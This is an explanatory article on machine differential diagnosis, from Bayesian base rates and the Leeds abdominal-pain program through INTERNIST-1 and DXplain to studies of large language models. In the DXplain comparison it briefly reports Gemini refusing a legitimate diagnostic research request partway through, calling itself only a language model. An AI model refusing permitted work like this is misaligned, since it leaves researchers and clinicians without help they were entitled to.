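# Differential diagnosis by machine: how a limited list of possible diseases makes it feasible, and where it fails

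## What a differential diagnosis is and why it suits a machine

A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's complaint, ranked by likelihood and danger. The term also covers narrowing that list with questions, an examination and tests. Physicians do this many times a day, mostly without writing the list down. Computer scientists have tried for decades to automate part of this work, and current attempts mostly use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and answer in text. Such a system usually serves as decision support, advising a clinician who makes the final decision.

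### One patient, from complaint to diagnosis

A 28-year-old woman walks into an emergency department with pain low on the right side of her abdomen. It began that morning. She has no fever, has not vomited and has never had a gynaecological illness. When the physician presses on the sore spot, her muscles tighten against the hand, a sign of irritation in the lining of the abdominal cavity. Each of these facts, including the symptoms and illnesses she has not had, is a finding, which means any symptom, sign, item of history or test result that serves as evidence.

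Before weighing the findings, the physician knows something about the likely causes, because women like her come in every week. *Development of the “POP” scoring system for predicting obstetric and gynecological diseases* (Okada, Okada and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the records of 740 women aged 16 to 49 who came to a Kyoto emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Digestive diseases accounted for 66% of them, menstrual pain for 7%, urinary diseases for 4%, and other gynaecological or obstetric diseases for 8.8%. Figures like these are base rates, which measure how common a condition is among the patients of a given place before anyone looks at the findings.

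Three of the 740 women had an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. At 0.4%, it would be near the bottom of a list ordered by likelihood alone. Physicians move it up because it is a must-not-miss condition, one they have to rule out even when it is improbable. A working list for this patient might consist of appendicitis, gastroenteritis, a ruptured ovarian cyst, a twisted ovary, pelvic infection, a kidney stone, and ectopic pregnancy.

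The findings then shift the weights. Okada's team built a score that gives one point each for past gynaecological disease, for pain without other symptoms, and for signs of irritation like the tightening muscles. A score's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. With a threshold of one point, the score flagged 63 of the 65 women who had gynaecological disease (a sensitivity of 0.97) but cleared only 264 of the other 675 (a specificity of 0.39). That makes it useful for ruling the disease out, since only two of the 266 women with no points had it, but nearly useless for ruling it in. With a threshold of three points, sensitivity falls to 0.23 and specificity rises to 0.99.

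The 28-year-old has two points. Of the 134 women in Kyoto with exactly two points, 24 (18%) had gynaecological disease. Her chance is double the base rate, but the disease is still unlikely. The team derived and tested the score on patients from the same hospital, so it may do worse elsewhere. Bayes' theorem is the rule for combining a base rate with the strength of a finding.

A negative pregnancy test almost rules out ectopic pregnancy. An ultrasound shows normal ovaries and a swollen appendix. A surgeon removes the appendix, and a pathologist confirms appendicitis under the microscope. Researchers call a confirmed diagnosis like this the reference diagnosis, and they treat it as correct when they score a physician or a program.

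Her case, written up as it stood before the scan, would be a vignette, a summary that stands in for a patient. Much of the research on diagnostic software uses vignettes. For example, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave the LLM GPT-4 twenty short cases with scans and had it list the five most likely diagnoses in order. The correct diagnosis came first in 65% of cases (top-1 accuracy) and was among the five in 80% (top-5 accuracy). A list can therefore help even when its first entry is wrong, provided somebody tests the others.

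### How short the list is

Medical classifications name thousands of diseases, but very few of them explain any one complaint. Osterwalder, Özkan and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Abdominal Pain*, studied 480 visits for abdominal pain at the University Hospital of Basel. They found more than 150 final diagnoses, and the 20 most common made up 63% of the total. Gastroenteritis led with 10.8%, just ahead of "nonspecific abdominal pain", a label for pain whose cause is unknown. Lung problems accounted for 39 of the cases, so the cause was not always in the abdomen.

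The pattern is similar in general practice. *Studies of the symptom abdominal pain* (2014), a review of 14 primary-care studies, reports that 7 to 19% of patients with abdominal pain have gastroenteritis, 3 to 13% have irritable bowel disease, and about 5% each have urinary causes and gastritis. Roughly one patient in ten has an acute disease that needs immediate treatment, and 1.9% have appendicitis. Physicians could not specify a cause in about a third of patients.

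A computer can easily go through a list of 150, but that is far too many for a physician at the bedside, who starts from a much shorter list. The classic account of how physicians solve cases comes from studies that the psychologist Arthur Elstein and colleagues published in 1978. Medical schools at the time taught students to complete the history and examination before forming hypotheses. According to *Comparison of Diagnostic Methods* (1980), practising physicians rarely if ever did that. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, write that physicians facing difficult cases form "a limited number of hypotheses" early, work out what else should be present if each were true, and look for it. *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice* reports the same pattern outside the specialist clinics where researchers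 first saw it. In 62 encounters with simulated patients, ordinary family physicians and internists formed several hypotheses early and used them to guide their questions.

The early guesses are often good. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) reports on 119 primary-care visits. Physicians had the correct hypothesis from the chief complaint alone in 78% of them, and from the history in another 16%. Examination and urgent laboratory tests did little except rule out alternatives. The researchers sensibly put "correct" in quotation marks, since few primary-care diagnoses are ever checked with a definitive test.

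Elstein and Schwarz write that in many complex cases the right answer is not among the first few diagnoses a physician considers, and that the physician can quickly become committed to a favourite diagnosis and find it hard to start again. Clinicians call stopping too soon premature closure, and *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* lists it as a common cause of error.

### How often physicians get it wrong

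The US National Academy of Medicine defines a diagnostic error as a failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's problem, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. Estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on the study's setting and method. *Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors* cites a US estimate of 5.08% of adult outpatients a year, or 12 million people. The rate is higher among hospital inpatients. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, from February 2026, reviewers found errors in 52 of 347 patients (15%). The errors harmed 43 of the 52, five of them severely.

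Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) give the best-known estimate of total harm in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*. They estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. For each of 15 dangerous vascular diseases, infections and cancers, they multiplied the number of new cases by the share that physicians miss and by the share of misses that do serious harm, then scaled the result up to all diseases.

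In an editorial in the same journal, *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) accept that the problem is large but criticize the calculation. It uses the same starting figure for every disease, serious harm in 30.8% of errors, which comes from five studies covering 1,216 errors in total. Two of the five asked physicians to recall an error, and people tend to remember the disastrous ones. Two more searched records that already showed signs of trouble. The fifth relied on voluntary incident reports and probably gave too low a figure. They also object to counting secondary diagnoses at full weight, and prefer the original team's more cautious estimate of about half a million people. Even for those people, they argue for saying that errors contributed to the harm, since nobody knows how many of the patients would have died anyway.

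A similar dispute in emergency medicine has been harsher. A 2022 report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, with Newman-Toker again as first author, estimated that emergency departments misdiagnose 5.7% of patients and seriously harm 0.3% (Springston, *Several Groups Deeply Concerned About AHRQ's ED Diagnostics Report*). Those rates came from three studies in Canada, Spain and Switzerland, which had 1,758 patients in total according to ACEP Now's *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (2023). The specialty's societies added in a joint letter (EMRA, 2022) that an emergency diagnosis is often preliminary, so a different diagnosis on the ward need not mean that anyone erred. The report's team answered that its estimated death rate agrees with autopsy studies, according to Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*.

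The societies have a point about preliminary diagnoses, but it also applies to more favorable figures. Osterwalder and colleagues found a missed diagnosis in 5.6% of their Basel visits, but they counted a miss whenever the diagnosis changed at a later related visit. An error rate of several percent per emergency visit looks defensible, though the death toll remains unsettled.

The disputed 30.8% has less effect on how the harm divides among diseases, because it applies to all of them. Newman-Toker and colleagues attribute half of all serious harm to their 15 diseases, and 39% to five of them: stroke, sepsis, pneumonia, blood clots in the veins and lung cancer. In *Burden of Harm From Diagnostic Error Still High*, Newman-Toker puts the miss rate at about 1.5% for heart attack and 17.5% for stroke, although the two diseases are about equally common. He suggests that efforts to improve stroke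 diagnosis could copy what hospitals did for heart attack.

*Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites a finding that faulty perception, bias and other failures of thought contribute to 74% of diagnostic errors. Late tests and lost messages also contribute, and a better list of possible diseases would not fix either problem.

### The case for a machine

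Diagnosis is unusual among professional tasks because the answer is nearly always already named in a textbook. An architect or a lawyer has to produce something new, while a diagnostician chooses from a small answer set, meaning all the conditions that a system allows as an answer. A program can keep all 150 of the Basel diagnoses under consideration throughout, and it need not favor one because it came up first.

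The evidence is easy to write down. In Basel, medical students went through the same list of 35 symptoms with every patient who could answer, day and night. At a family clinic in Tokyo, patients or their relatives entered up to two complaints on a touch panel.

The decision-support program at that clinic, described in *Final diagnoses and probability of new reason-for-encounter at an urban clinic* (Fukushi, Ishibashi and Nago, 2017), stored the complaints and final diagnoses of 11,688 patients over four years and showed physicians the running totals. Of the children who came with a fever, 6.0% had strep throat. Among those who also had a throat complaint, the figure was 25.5%. Physicians without such a table have to estimate, and *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* reports that 553 primary-care practitioners overestimated the probability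 of disease both before and after a test. According to *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a good diagnostician has to judge how well the patient matches a disease and how common that disease is in patients like this one. The second judgement is largely a matter of counting, which a computer can do from stored records like the clinic's.

Diagnosis also suits a machine because many diagnoses can be checked within days by an operation, a bacterial culture or a scan. Developers can therefore train a program on known answers and measure how often it is right. The program can be useful without outperforming the physician, as long as it adds the missing condition to the list in time for someone to test for it. Because 15 diseases account for so much of the harm from misdiagnosis, even a system that did little more than prompt physicians to consider stroke and sepsis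 at the right moments could do a lot of good.

Choosing a treatment is a different kind of problem from diagnosis, because two patients with the same disease can make opposite choices without either being wrong. In *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems*, Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, imagines two men of 68 with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. They can have surgery or radiation, which can cause incontinence and sexual problems, or regular monitoring. In a study that followed more than 82,000 men for 15 years, fewer than 3 in 100 died of the cancer whether they chose treatment or monitoring, though it spread about twice as often in men who chose monitoring. One of the two men is otherwise healthy and cannot bear to wait, so he has treatment. The other has advanced heart failure, which is a more immediate threat than the tumour, so his doctor recommends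 monitoring.

Parsons attributes the difference to the doctor's knowledge of the person. That seems the weaker half of the argument, since a patient can tell a program about his heart and his dread of waiting. The stronger half is that no pathologist will ever report that the first man should have chosen monitoring, so there are no right answers to train a program on and only opinions to score it against. The boundary between diagnosis and choosing a treatment isn't sharp, though, because some diagnoses all but dictate the treatment, and deciding when to stop testing already involves judging which risks are worth taking.

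### What the case depends on

The 28-year-old with appendicitis suits the argument perfectly, and plenty of patients do not. It holds only where five conditions do.

1. The true condition is on the list. A program limited to Basel's 20 commonest diagnoses could not have named 37% of what physicians there found. Lengthening the list helps, at the price of more candidates to tell apart.

2. Someone can obtain and record the findings that separate the candidates. Okada and colleagues note that in Japan physicians other than gynaecologists very rarely get to perform a vaginal examination or a transvaginal ultrasound. Their records mention atypical genital bleeding in 2 of 740 women, too few to show whether it predicts anything.

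3. The frequencies fit the place. In Lippi (2016), in *Epidemiology and outcomes of acute abdominal pain*, renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone, makes up 31% of 5,340 cases at one large urban emergency department. In Basel urinary stones accounted for 5.8% of diagnoses in patients under 65. Part of that gap may come from who counts as having abdominal pain, but a program that carried one hospital's figures to the other would rank its list wrongly all day. Age matters as much as place. At the Tokyo clinic fever stayed unexplained in 9.5% of adults under 65 and in 40.1% of older patients.

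4. Somebody can check the answer. Often nobody can. More than half of the 928 emergency patients in *Analysis of readmissions to the emergency department* left with the label "other or unidentified abdominal pain". *One-Month Follow-Up of Patients with Unspecified Abdominal Pain* cites earlier studies with a lower share, in which 28% to 36% of such patients went home without a definite diagnosis. Price, Gibson and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnoses after newly recorded abdominal pain in primary care*, searched the records of 125,793 British patients aged 40 and over for 44 diagnoses in the year after a new abdominal pain. More than 70% had none of them. Many presumably just got better, which is good for the patient and leaves a program with nothing to learn from.

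5. Someone catches a wrong answer before it does harm. Basel patients who came back with a related problem did so after a median of five days. That is soon enough for most gallstones and much too late for a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. At the University Hospital of Bonn, Breßer, Röttgen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk factors of in-hospital mortality in adult emergency department patients*, counted 94 deaths among 6,370 visits for abdominal pain. The commonest diagnoses in the records of those who died were vascular or bleeding disorders, loss of blood supply to the bowel, and cancer, though the team did not establish what caused each death. On arrival, 66 of those 94 patients had received one of the three less urgent triage categories. The team cautions that this does not prove the triage wrong. It does mean that most of the patients who died had not looked like emergencies at the door.

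## Building the list of diseases and ranking it

To rank the conditions that might explain a patient's pain, a program needs each condition's base rate and how often people with that condition show the patient's findings. It combines these numbers using Bayes' theorem, multiplying them together for each condition and then dividing each product by the sum of all the products, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

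### Bayes' theorem with three diseases

For two findings the formula is:

P(disease | findings) = P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) ÷ S

The vertical bar means "given", and S is the sum of the same product over every disease on the list. A disease missing from the list gets no probability, and its share goes to the listed diseases.

Multiplying the probabilities of the findings is valid only if the findings are independent given the disease. Among people with appendicitis, for example, those whose pain has moved to the lower right abdomen must be as likely as the others to tense their muscles under the physician's hand, a sign called guarding. With this assumption, a program needs only 35 numbers per disease to cover the 35 symptoms on the Basel students' list. Otherwise, it would need a probability for each of the roughly 34 billion combinations of those symptoms.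 Programmers call the simplified method naive Bayes.

A hypothetical surgical ward sees only three conditions in patients with abdominal pain. A patient arrives with guarding and pain that has moved to the lower right abdomen.

| Condition | Base rate | Chance of pain moving to lower right | Chance of guarding | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonspecific pain | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00900 | 8% |
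| Appendicitis | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10500 | 90% |
| Gallbladder inflammation | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.00225 | 2% |

The products add up to 0.11625, and appendicitis accounts for 90% of that. Suppose the same patient went instead to a walk-in clinic, where 90% of people with abdominal pain have nonspecific pain and 5% have each of the other two conditions. The products would then be 0.0135 for nonspecific pain, 0.0210 for appendicitis and 0.00075 for the third condition. Appendicitis would fall to 60% of the total, and nonspecific pain would make up 38%.

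In both places, the patient is the same and the two findings together are 28 times as likely in appendicitis as in nonspecific pain (0.42 against 0.015). But nonspecific pain is 2.4 times as common as appendicitis on the ward and 18 times as common at the clinic. A surgeon might reasonably operate at a 90% probability of appendicitis and want a scan first at 60%, so a program that used the ward's base rates at the clinic could lead to needless operations.

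Independence is also false for many pairs of findings. Suppose the clinic's form has one box for guarding and another for "tense abdomen", and physicians always tick both or neither. The program then counts the same sign twice, and the probability of appendicitis rises from 60% to 87% without any new evidence. *BayesPath* (2026), which describes an AI system for reading pathology slides, lists this overcounting among the known weaknesses of Bayesian diagnosis. It also cites a remedy called tempering, which reduces the weight of each observation. Here, taking the square root of the probabilities for each of the two boxes brings appendicitis back to exactly 60%. Overcounting often leaves the order of the list intact but makes the percentages too extreme, which matters most to anyone who uses them to decide whether to operate.

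### The Leeds abdominal pain program

In 1971 the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds tried this kind of calculation on real patients. They chose acute abdominal pain because surgeons usually diagnose it from symptoms and signs, an operation often confirms the diagnosis, and a handful of conditions explains nearly every case. Their program covered seven: nonspecific pain, appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, small-bowel obstruction, pancreatitis, perforated ulcer and diverticular disease. Over 11 months the surgical unit admitted 304 patients who met the study's criteria, and all but eight had one of these seven conditions.

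The team entered the findings that the registrar, a surgeon in mid-training, had recorded on first seeing the patient. They kept the program's answer from the surgeons so that it could not influence treatment, and later compared the program's and the clinicians' diagnoses with the final one. The program's top-ranked disease was correct in 279 of the 304 cases (91.8%). The most senior clinician to see each patient was correct in 242 (79.6%), the registrars in 77.0% and the house surgeons, the most junior doctors, in 72.2%. The team counted the eight patients with unlisted conditions, and two whose findings the clinicians could not agree on, as failures of the program.

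The program did better than the senior clinicians mostly because it separated appendicitis from nonspecific pain more accurately. It identified 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis and wrongly gave that diagnosis to six patients with nonspecific pain. The clinicians identified 75 and wrongly gave the diagnosis to 27.

The senior clinicians often had the advantage of seeing the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The program had advantages too. Its developers ran it in their own hospital, on a ward whose patients fitted its short list almost perfectly. About half of the patients had nonspecific pain, so a program that always gave that diagnosis would have scored 49%.

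The surgeons also got better during the study. Over a longer series of 552 patients, the share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial closed in August 1972, it gradually rose back towards its old level. Careful recording and regular feedback may therefore have produced some of the improvement that people credited to the computer.

Adams, Chan, de Dombal and colleagues tested this possibility in a much larger trial, reported in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986). They installed the program in eight British hospitals and compared 4,075 patients from before the installation with 12,662 from afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient diagnosed 45.6% of cases correctly before and 65.3% after. The share of inflamed appendices that had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference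 that could easily be chance.

In four of the hospitals, the team divided 112 doctors into groups with different kinds of help. Doctors who only filled in a structured form improved their diagnostic accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, while those who also used the computer reached 64.8%. More than half the gain therefore came from the form, which made doctors ask every patient the same questions. Part of the overall improvement also came from doctors giving a diagnosis more often, because the trial counted a missing diagnosis as an error and the share of patients without one fell from 14% to 2%. The before-and-after design also leaves room for other explanations, such as people's tendency to work harder when they are being studied.

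The program did much worse than it had in 1971. Adams and colleagues knew both its top-ranked disease and the final diagnosis in 5,739 cases, and the two matched in 68.2%. Doctors had skipped the computer for some patients whose diagnosis seemed obvious, but including those patients raises the figure only to just over 70%. The team attributes the drop to the doctors, who were more junior than the registrars of 1971. That is plausible, since doctors judge guarding by touch, and a program cannot correct a sign that they have misread. The program's numbers could also explain the drop. They now came from 6,000 patients in 13 countries, so they were averages over many hospitals and may have described any single hospital poorly. The trial cannot separate the two explanations.

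The program's accuracy at Leeds was a poor predictor of its accuracy elsewhere. But even a program that was right only 68% of the time helped doctors who had been right 46% of the time.

### From seven diseases to thousands

A list of seven diseases doesn't help a physician whose patient has fatigue and swollen joints. In the 1970s, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople, at the University of Pittsburgh, set out to build a program that covered all of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes the program, which held more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings after 15 person-years of work.

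At that size they could not use Bayes' theorem directly, because for most pairs of disease and finding nobody had published the probability. They used ratings based on the literature and on expert judgement:

- *Evoking strength*, from 0 to 5, rates how strongly a finding points to a disease. At 5, the finding occurs in no other disease.
- *Frequency*, from 1 to 5, rates how often people with the disease have the finding.
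- *Import*, from 1 to 5, rates how badly a finding needs an explanation, whatever the disease. Doctors can ignore a 1, while some diagnosis has to account for a 5.

The program converts each rating into points.

| Rating | Finding present and explained (evoking strength) | Finding expected but absent (frequency) | Finding present but unexplained (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | n/a | n/a |
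| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

A consultation then goes as follows.

1. The physician types in the findings that are present and those that are absent. For each one that is present, the program retrieves every disease that can cause it, and these diseases form the master list.

2. The program scores each disease. Imagine a patient with a history of alcoholism, jaundice, fever, tenderness under the right ribs and spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin. In the program's profile of alcoholic hepatitis, these findings have evoking strengths of 2, 1, 0, 2 and 2, so they earn 10, 4, 1, 10 and 10 points, a total of 35. The patient has not been vomiting, which most people with the disease do (frequency 4), and that costs 15 points. If the patient also has a finding of import 3 that the disease cannot explain, the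 score drops by another 10, to 10.

3. The program sorts the diseases by score and sets aside those far below the leader.

4. It works out which of the remaining diseases compete with the leader. Two diseases compete if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them does alone. If one explains the jaundice and the other explains the swollen joints, they do not compete, and the patient may have both.

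5. If the leader has no competitors, or is at least 90 points ahead of the nearest, the program concludes that the patient has it. Otherwise it asks for more findings, with a strategy that depends on how close the scores are.

6. The program removes the findings that the concluded disease explains and starts again with the rest. Diseases with known links to the concluded one get bonus points. It stops when nothing important remains unexplained, or lists the contenders if it runs out of useful questions.

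Adding points is similar to applying Bayes' theorem, because multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms. The important difference is how the two methods handle base rates. A naive Bayes program stores them separately, so a new hospital can substitute its own. INTERNIST-1 mixes them into the evoking strengths, since how strongly jaundice suggests alcoholic hepatitis depends partly on how common the disease is locally. Moving the program to a different population would in principle mean revising thousands of ratings.

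Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. They excluded 23 others that had a major diagnosis the program did not contain. Of the 43 major diagnoses in the 19 cases, the program got 25 right, the hospital's own clinicians 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal 35. That is a respectable score for a program that relies on a table of points, but Miller and colleagues concluded that it was too unreliable for clinical use.

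The program's most common error, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. In one case it concluded that the patient had brain impairment from liver failure and attributed the patient's low blood potassium to it. Low potassium helps cause that impairment, so it needed a separate explanation, but the program had already crossed it off and could not go back. The program also counted related findings twice. People with excess bilirubin in the blood usually have it in the urine as well, and the program awarded points for both. Miller and colleagues write that such pairs push the most common explanation too far up the list.

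Its developers transferred the knowledge base to Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a commercial program for personal computers. Results with QMR depended on who used it. In one evaluation, two physicians who were familiar with the program but not expert in it each entered chart findings for the same 154 patients, all of whom had been referred with an undiagnosed illness. One physician obtained the correct diagnosis in 40% of cases and the other in 36%.

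Massachusetts General Hospital developed DXplain in the 1980s, and it is still in use. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) report in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* that it holds more than 2,680 disease profiles, over 6,100 findings, and hundreds of thousands of data points that connect them. Users choose findings from the program's own vocabulary and get a ranked list of diseases. Clicking on a disease shows which findings support it and which others would add support. When the findings are vague and fit many diseases equally well, DXplain ranks common diseases above rare ones. Some versions list the leading rare diseases separately so that users do not overlook them.

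*Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1994) compared the commercial programs DXplain, QMR, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients, and the researchers entered them into each program using its own vocabulary. They scored the ranked lists on several measures, and no program was best on all of them. Iliad ranked diseases by Bayesian probability and QMR by points, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer either method.

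### Ranking without a table

An LLM consists of billions of numerical weights, with no list of diseases, no fixed vocabulary of findings and no table to connect them. Its developers set the weights by training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Given a case and a request for a ranked differential, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A disease appears first because its name was a likely continuation of the case description. The second entry depends on both the case and the first entry. Further training on examples and graded answers makes useful continuations more likely without changing this procedure.

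Simple associations between words could in principle supply much of what such a model needs. To test how much, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025, *Counting Clues*) built a naive Bayes program from text alone. They took 719 diagnosis questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with five possible answers, and used an LLM to pick out five clinical concepts per question. For each possible answer, the program counted how often the disease appeared in the training text of OLMo, an open model, and how often it appeared near each of the five concepts. The program answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.1% for OLMo itself and 20% for guessing. When the test was repeated with LLaMA 65B and a reconstruction of its training text, the program scored 44.5% and the LLM 47.0%.

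The overlap in their answers is evidence that the LLMs were not merely counting words. OLMo and the counting program were both right on 24.8% of the questions, only slightly more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. Their scores were similar, but they often got different questions right. Newer LLMs answer far more of these questions correctly than either LLM tested here. The experiment does show that a base rate learned from text would measure how often people write about a disease, which can differ from how often it occurs because doctors rarely publish reports of common illnesses such as ordinary gastroenteritis.

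*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's token probabilities can be used to estimate the probability of a disease. It used records from 660 hospital patients and two models that are now old, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B. The models were asked whether each patient had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure, and the probability of the token for "yes" was taken as the estimate. This method scored 49.9 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation of the sick from the well. The probabilities all lay between 0.323 and 0.337, whatever the patient's condition. Asking the models to write a percentage scored 50.9. An ordinary statistical classifier trained on the same hospital's records did better on all three conditions.

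Gao and colleagues also trained a classifier on the models' internal numbers, and for sepsis it nearly matched the one that used the raw records. These numbers contained useful information about the patient that neither the token probabilities nor the stated percentages conveyed. Newer models may well give better percentages, but a token probability still measures how likely a piece of text is, and someone has to check it against real patients before using it as the probability of a disease.

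Physicians mostly gain convenience and range from an LLM. It accepts a case as the doctor wrote it, including spelling mistakes, and can name any condition that appears in its training text. The user can also dispute its answers. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* points out that earlier AI systems that generated differentials from X-rays or photographs of skin did not let users discuss them in ordinary language.

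One drawback is that nobody can inspect an LLM and find the number that put appendicitis above gastroenteritis. The LLM can write an explanation, but that is also generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the ranking. The ranking is also less stable, since the model usually picks its tokens with some randomness and can produce a different list for the same case on a second attempt.

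The order of the findings can also affect an LLM's diagnosis. A naive Bayes program multiplies probabilities, so it reaches the same result in any order, but an LLM may not. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, split 1,050 published cases into about 26 pieces of evidence each and showed them to nine LLMs one piece at a time. After each piece, the model could wait for more or choose one of ten diagnoses. Shuffling the early pieces changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these changes occurred because a model stopped sooner in one order than in the other, or never answered. But outcomes also differed substantially when a model had seen exactly the same evidence by the same point in both orders.

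In those cases, the models assigned nearly identical probabilities to the ten diagnoses in both orders. The instability therefore seems to come more from how the models turn probabilities into an answer than from how they weigh the evidence. All nine were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the strongest commercial systems may be more stable.

### DXplain against two LLMs

Feldman and colleagues compared the old approach with two LLMs, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 (March 2024 versions), on 36 difficult cases from three academic medical centres. The cases were over 20 years old but appear to be unpublished, so the LLMs are unlikely to have been trained on them. The researchers asked each LLM for a ranked list of at least 25 diagnoses. Halfway through, Gemini began replying that it was only a language model and could not help, so they had to reword the request.

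Preparing the cases for DXplain took much more work than preparing them for the LLMs, which received the text as it was. For DXplain, six physicians marked the findings in the case descriptions, three to a case, and two members of the DXplain team then translated the findings into DXplain's vocabulary.

| Correct diagnosis on the list | DXplain, all findings | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
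| Among the first 25, without laboratory results | 20 of 36 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| Among the first 25, with laboratory results | 26 of 36 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| Among the first 5, with laboratory results | 14 of 36 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

DXplain scored higher on every measure, but the fairest reading is a tie. With 36 cases, none of the differences was statistically significant. The laboratory that ran the study also makes DXplain, whose knowledge base happened to contain all 36 diagnoses.

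OpenAI and Google have since replaced these models, so the scores are weak evidence of how DXplain would compare with a current LLM. Newer models still have the problem. Researchers who tested 21 LLMs during 2025 found frequent failures, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*.

DXplain left nine diagnoses off its lists, and its developers could explain why. One patient with a tear in the wall of the aorta had been in pain for three weeks, and DXplain ranked the tear too low because its table counted a long history too heavily against that disease. In another case, the profile of the correct disease lacked one of the patient's findings. Someone can correct both entries in an afternoon and know that the corrections will hold. Correcting the diagnoses that GPT-4 missed would require more training, which could affect other cases in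 ways that are hard to predict.

The systems also missed different cases. Across all versions of the input that the researchers tried, DXplain found the correct diagnosis in 7 of the 12 cases that GPT-4 missed and 9 of the 14 that Gemini missed, while each LLM found it in 4 of the 9 that DXplain missed. A physician who consulted both kinds of system would have had a better chance of seeing the right disease, but would have had to read two lists of 25 diagnoses.

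### When the base rates are wrong

In the invented example, moving a patient from a ward to a clinic lowered the probability of appendicitis from 90% to 60%. Base rates differ more between real settings than in the example. On de Dombal's ward, 28% of patients had appendicitis, compared with 1.9% in the primary-care studies of abdominal pain. If the example's base rates are changed to 93% for nonspecific pain, 2% for appendicitis and 5% for gallbladder inflammation, the same two findings give appendicitis a probability of 36%, lower than that of nonspecific pain. Base rates also vary by region. Kidney stones were far more common in Lippi's emergency department than in Basel.

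Replacing the base rates may not be enough, because the frequency of each finding in each disease can change as well. People tend to see a general practitioner earlier in an illness than they reach a surgical ward, so fewer of those with appendicitis will have guarding yet. It would be safer to measure both again in the new setting.

An LLM has no column of base rates that a user can replace. The user can describe the clinic in the prompt or include examples of its patients, but the ranking may not shift by the right amount. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* tested the use of examples on two sets of hospital records, one of them from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Examples of similar patients improved the predictions of OpenAI's GPT models in most of the comparisons, but conventional models trained on the hospitals' own data still did better. The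 study didn't test differential diagnosis, and one of its models, GPT-3.5, is several generations old. Local data should still keep some of its advantage as LLMs improve, because general text doesn't show which illnesses a particular hospital saw last winter.

Base rates also differ between groups of patients, and a good diagnostician takes this into account. Ectopic pregnancy belongs on the list for a woman of 28 and not for a man. A program errs when it exaggerates a real difference. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini write 36,000 case descriptions of American patients with 18 conditions, then compared the patients' race and sex with published US figures.

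For the typical condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high with o3-mini and 31 points too high with DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study of GPT-4 had found an excess of 15 points. Both newer models also exaggerated the share of whichever sex has the condition more often. When Docking and colleagues read a sample of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, they found no figures, only phrases like "more prevalent in" that give the direction of a difference but not its size. They suggest that the extra reasoning may worsen the exaggeration by bringing up the stereotype explicitly.

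Writing a case is a different task from diagnosing one, but Bayes' theorem connects them. Suppose 40% of the people with a disease are Black, but a model writes cases as if 60% were. If it used the same figure in diagnosis, it would overstate the disease's base rate among Black patients by half and understate it among everyone else by a third. The understatement is easy to overlook, and it could lead the model to miss the disease in a white or Asian patient.

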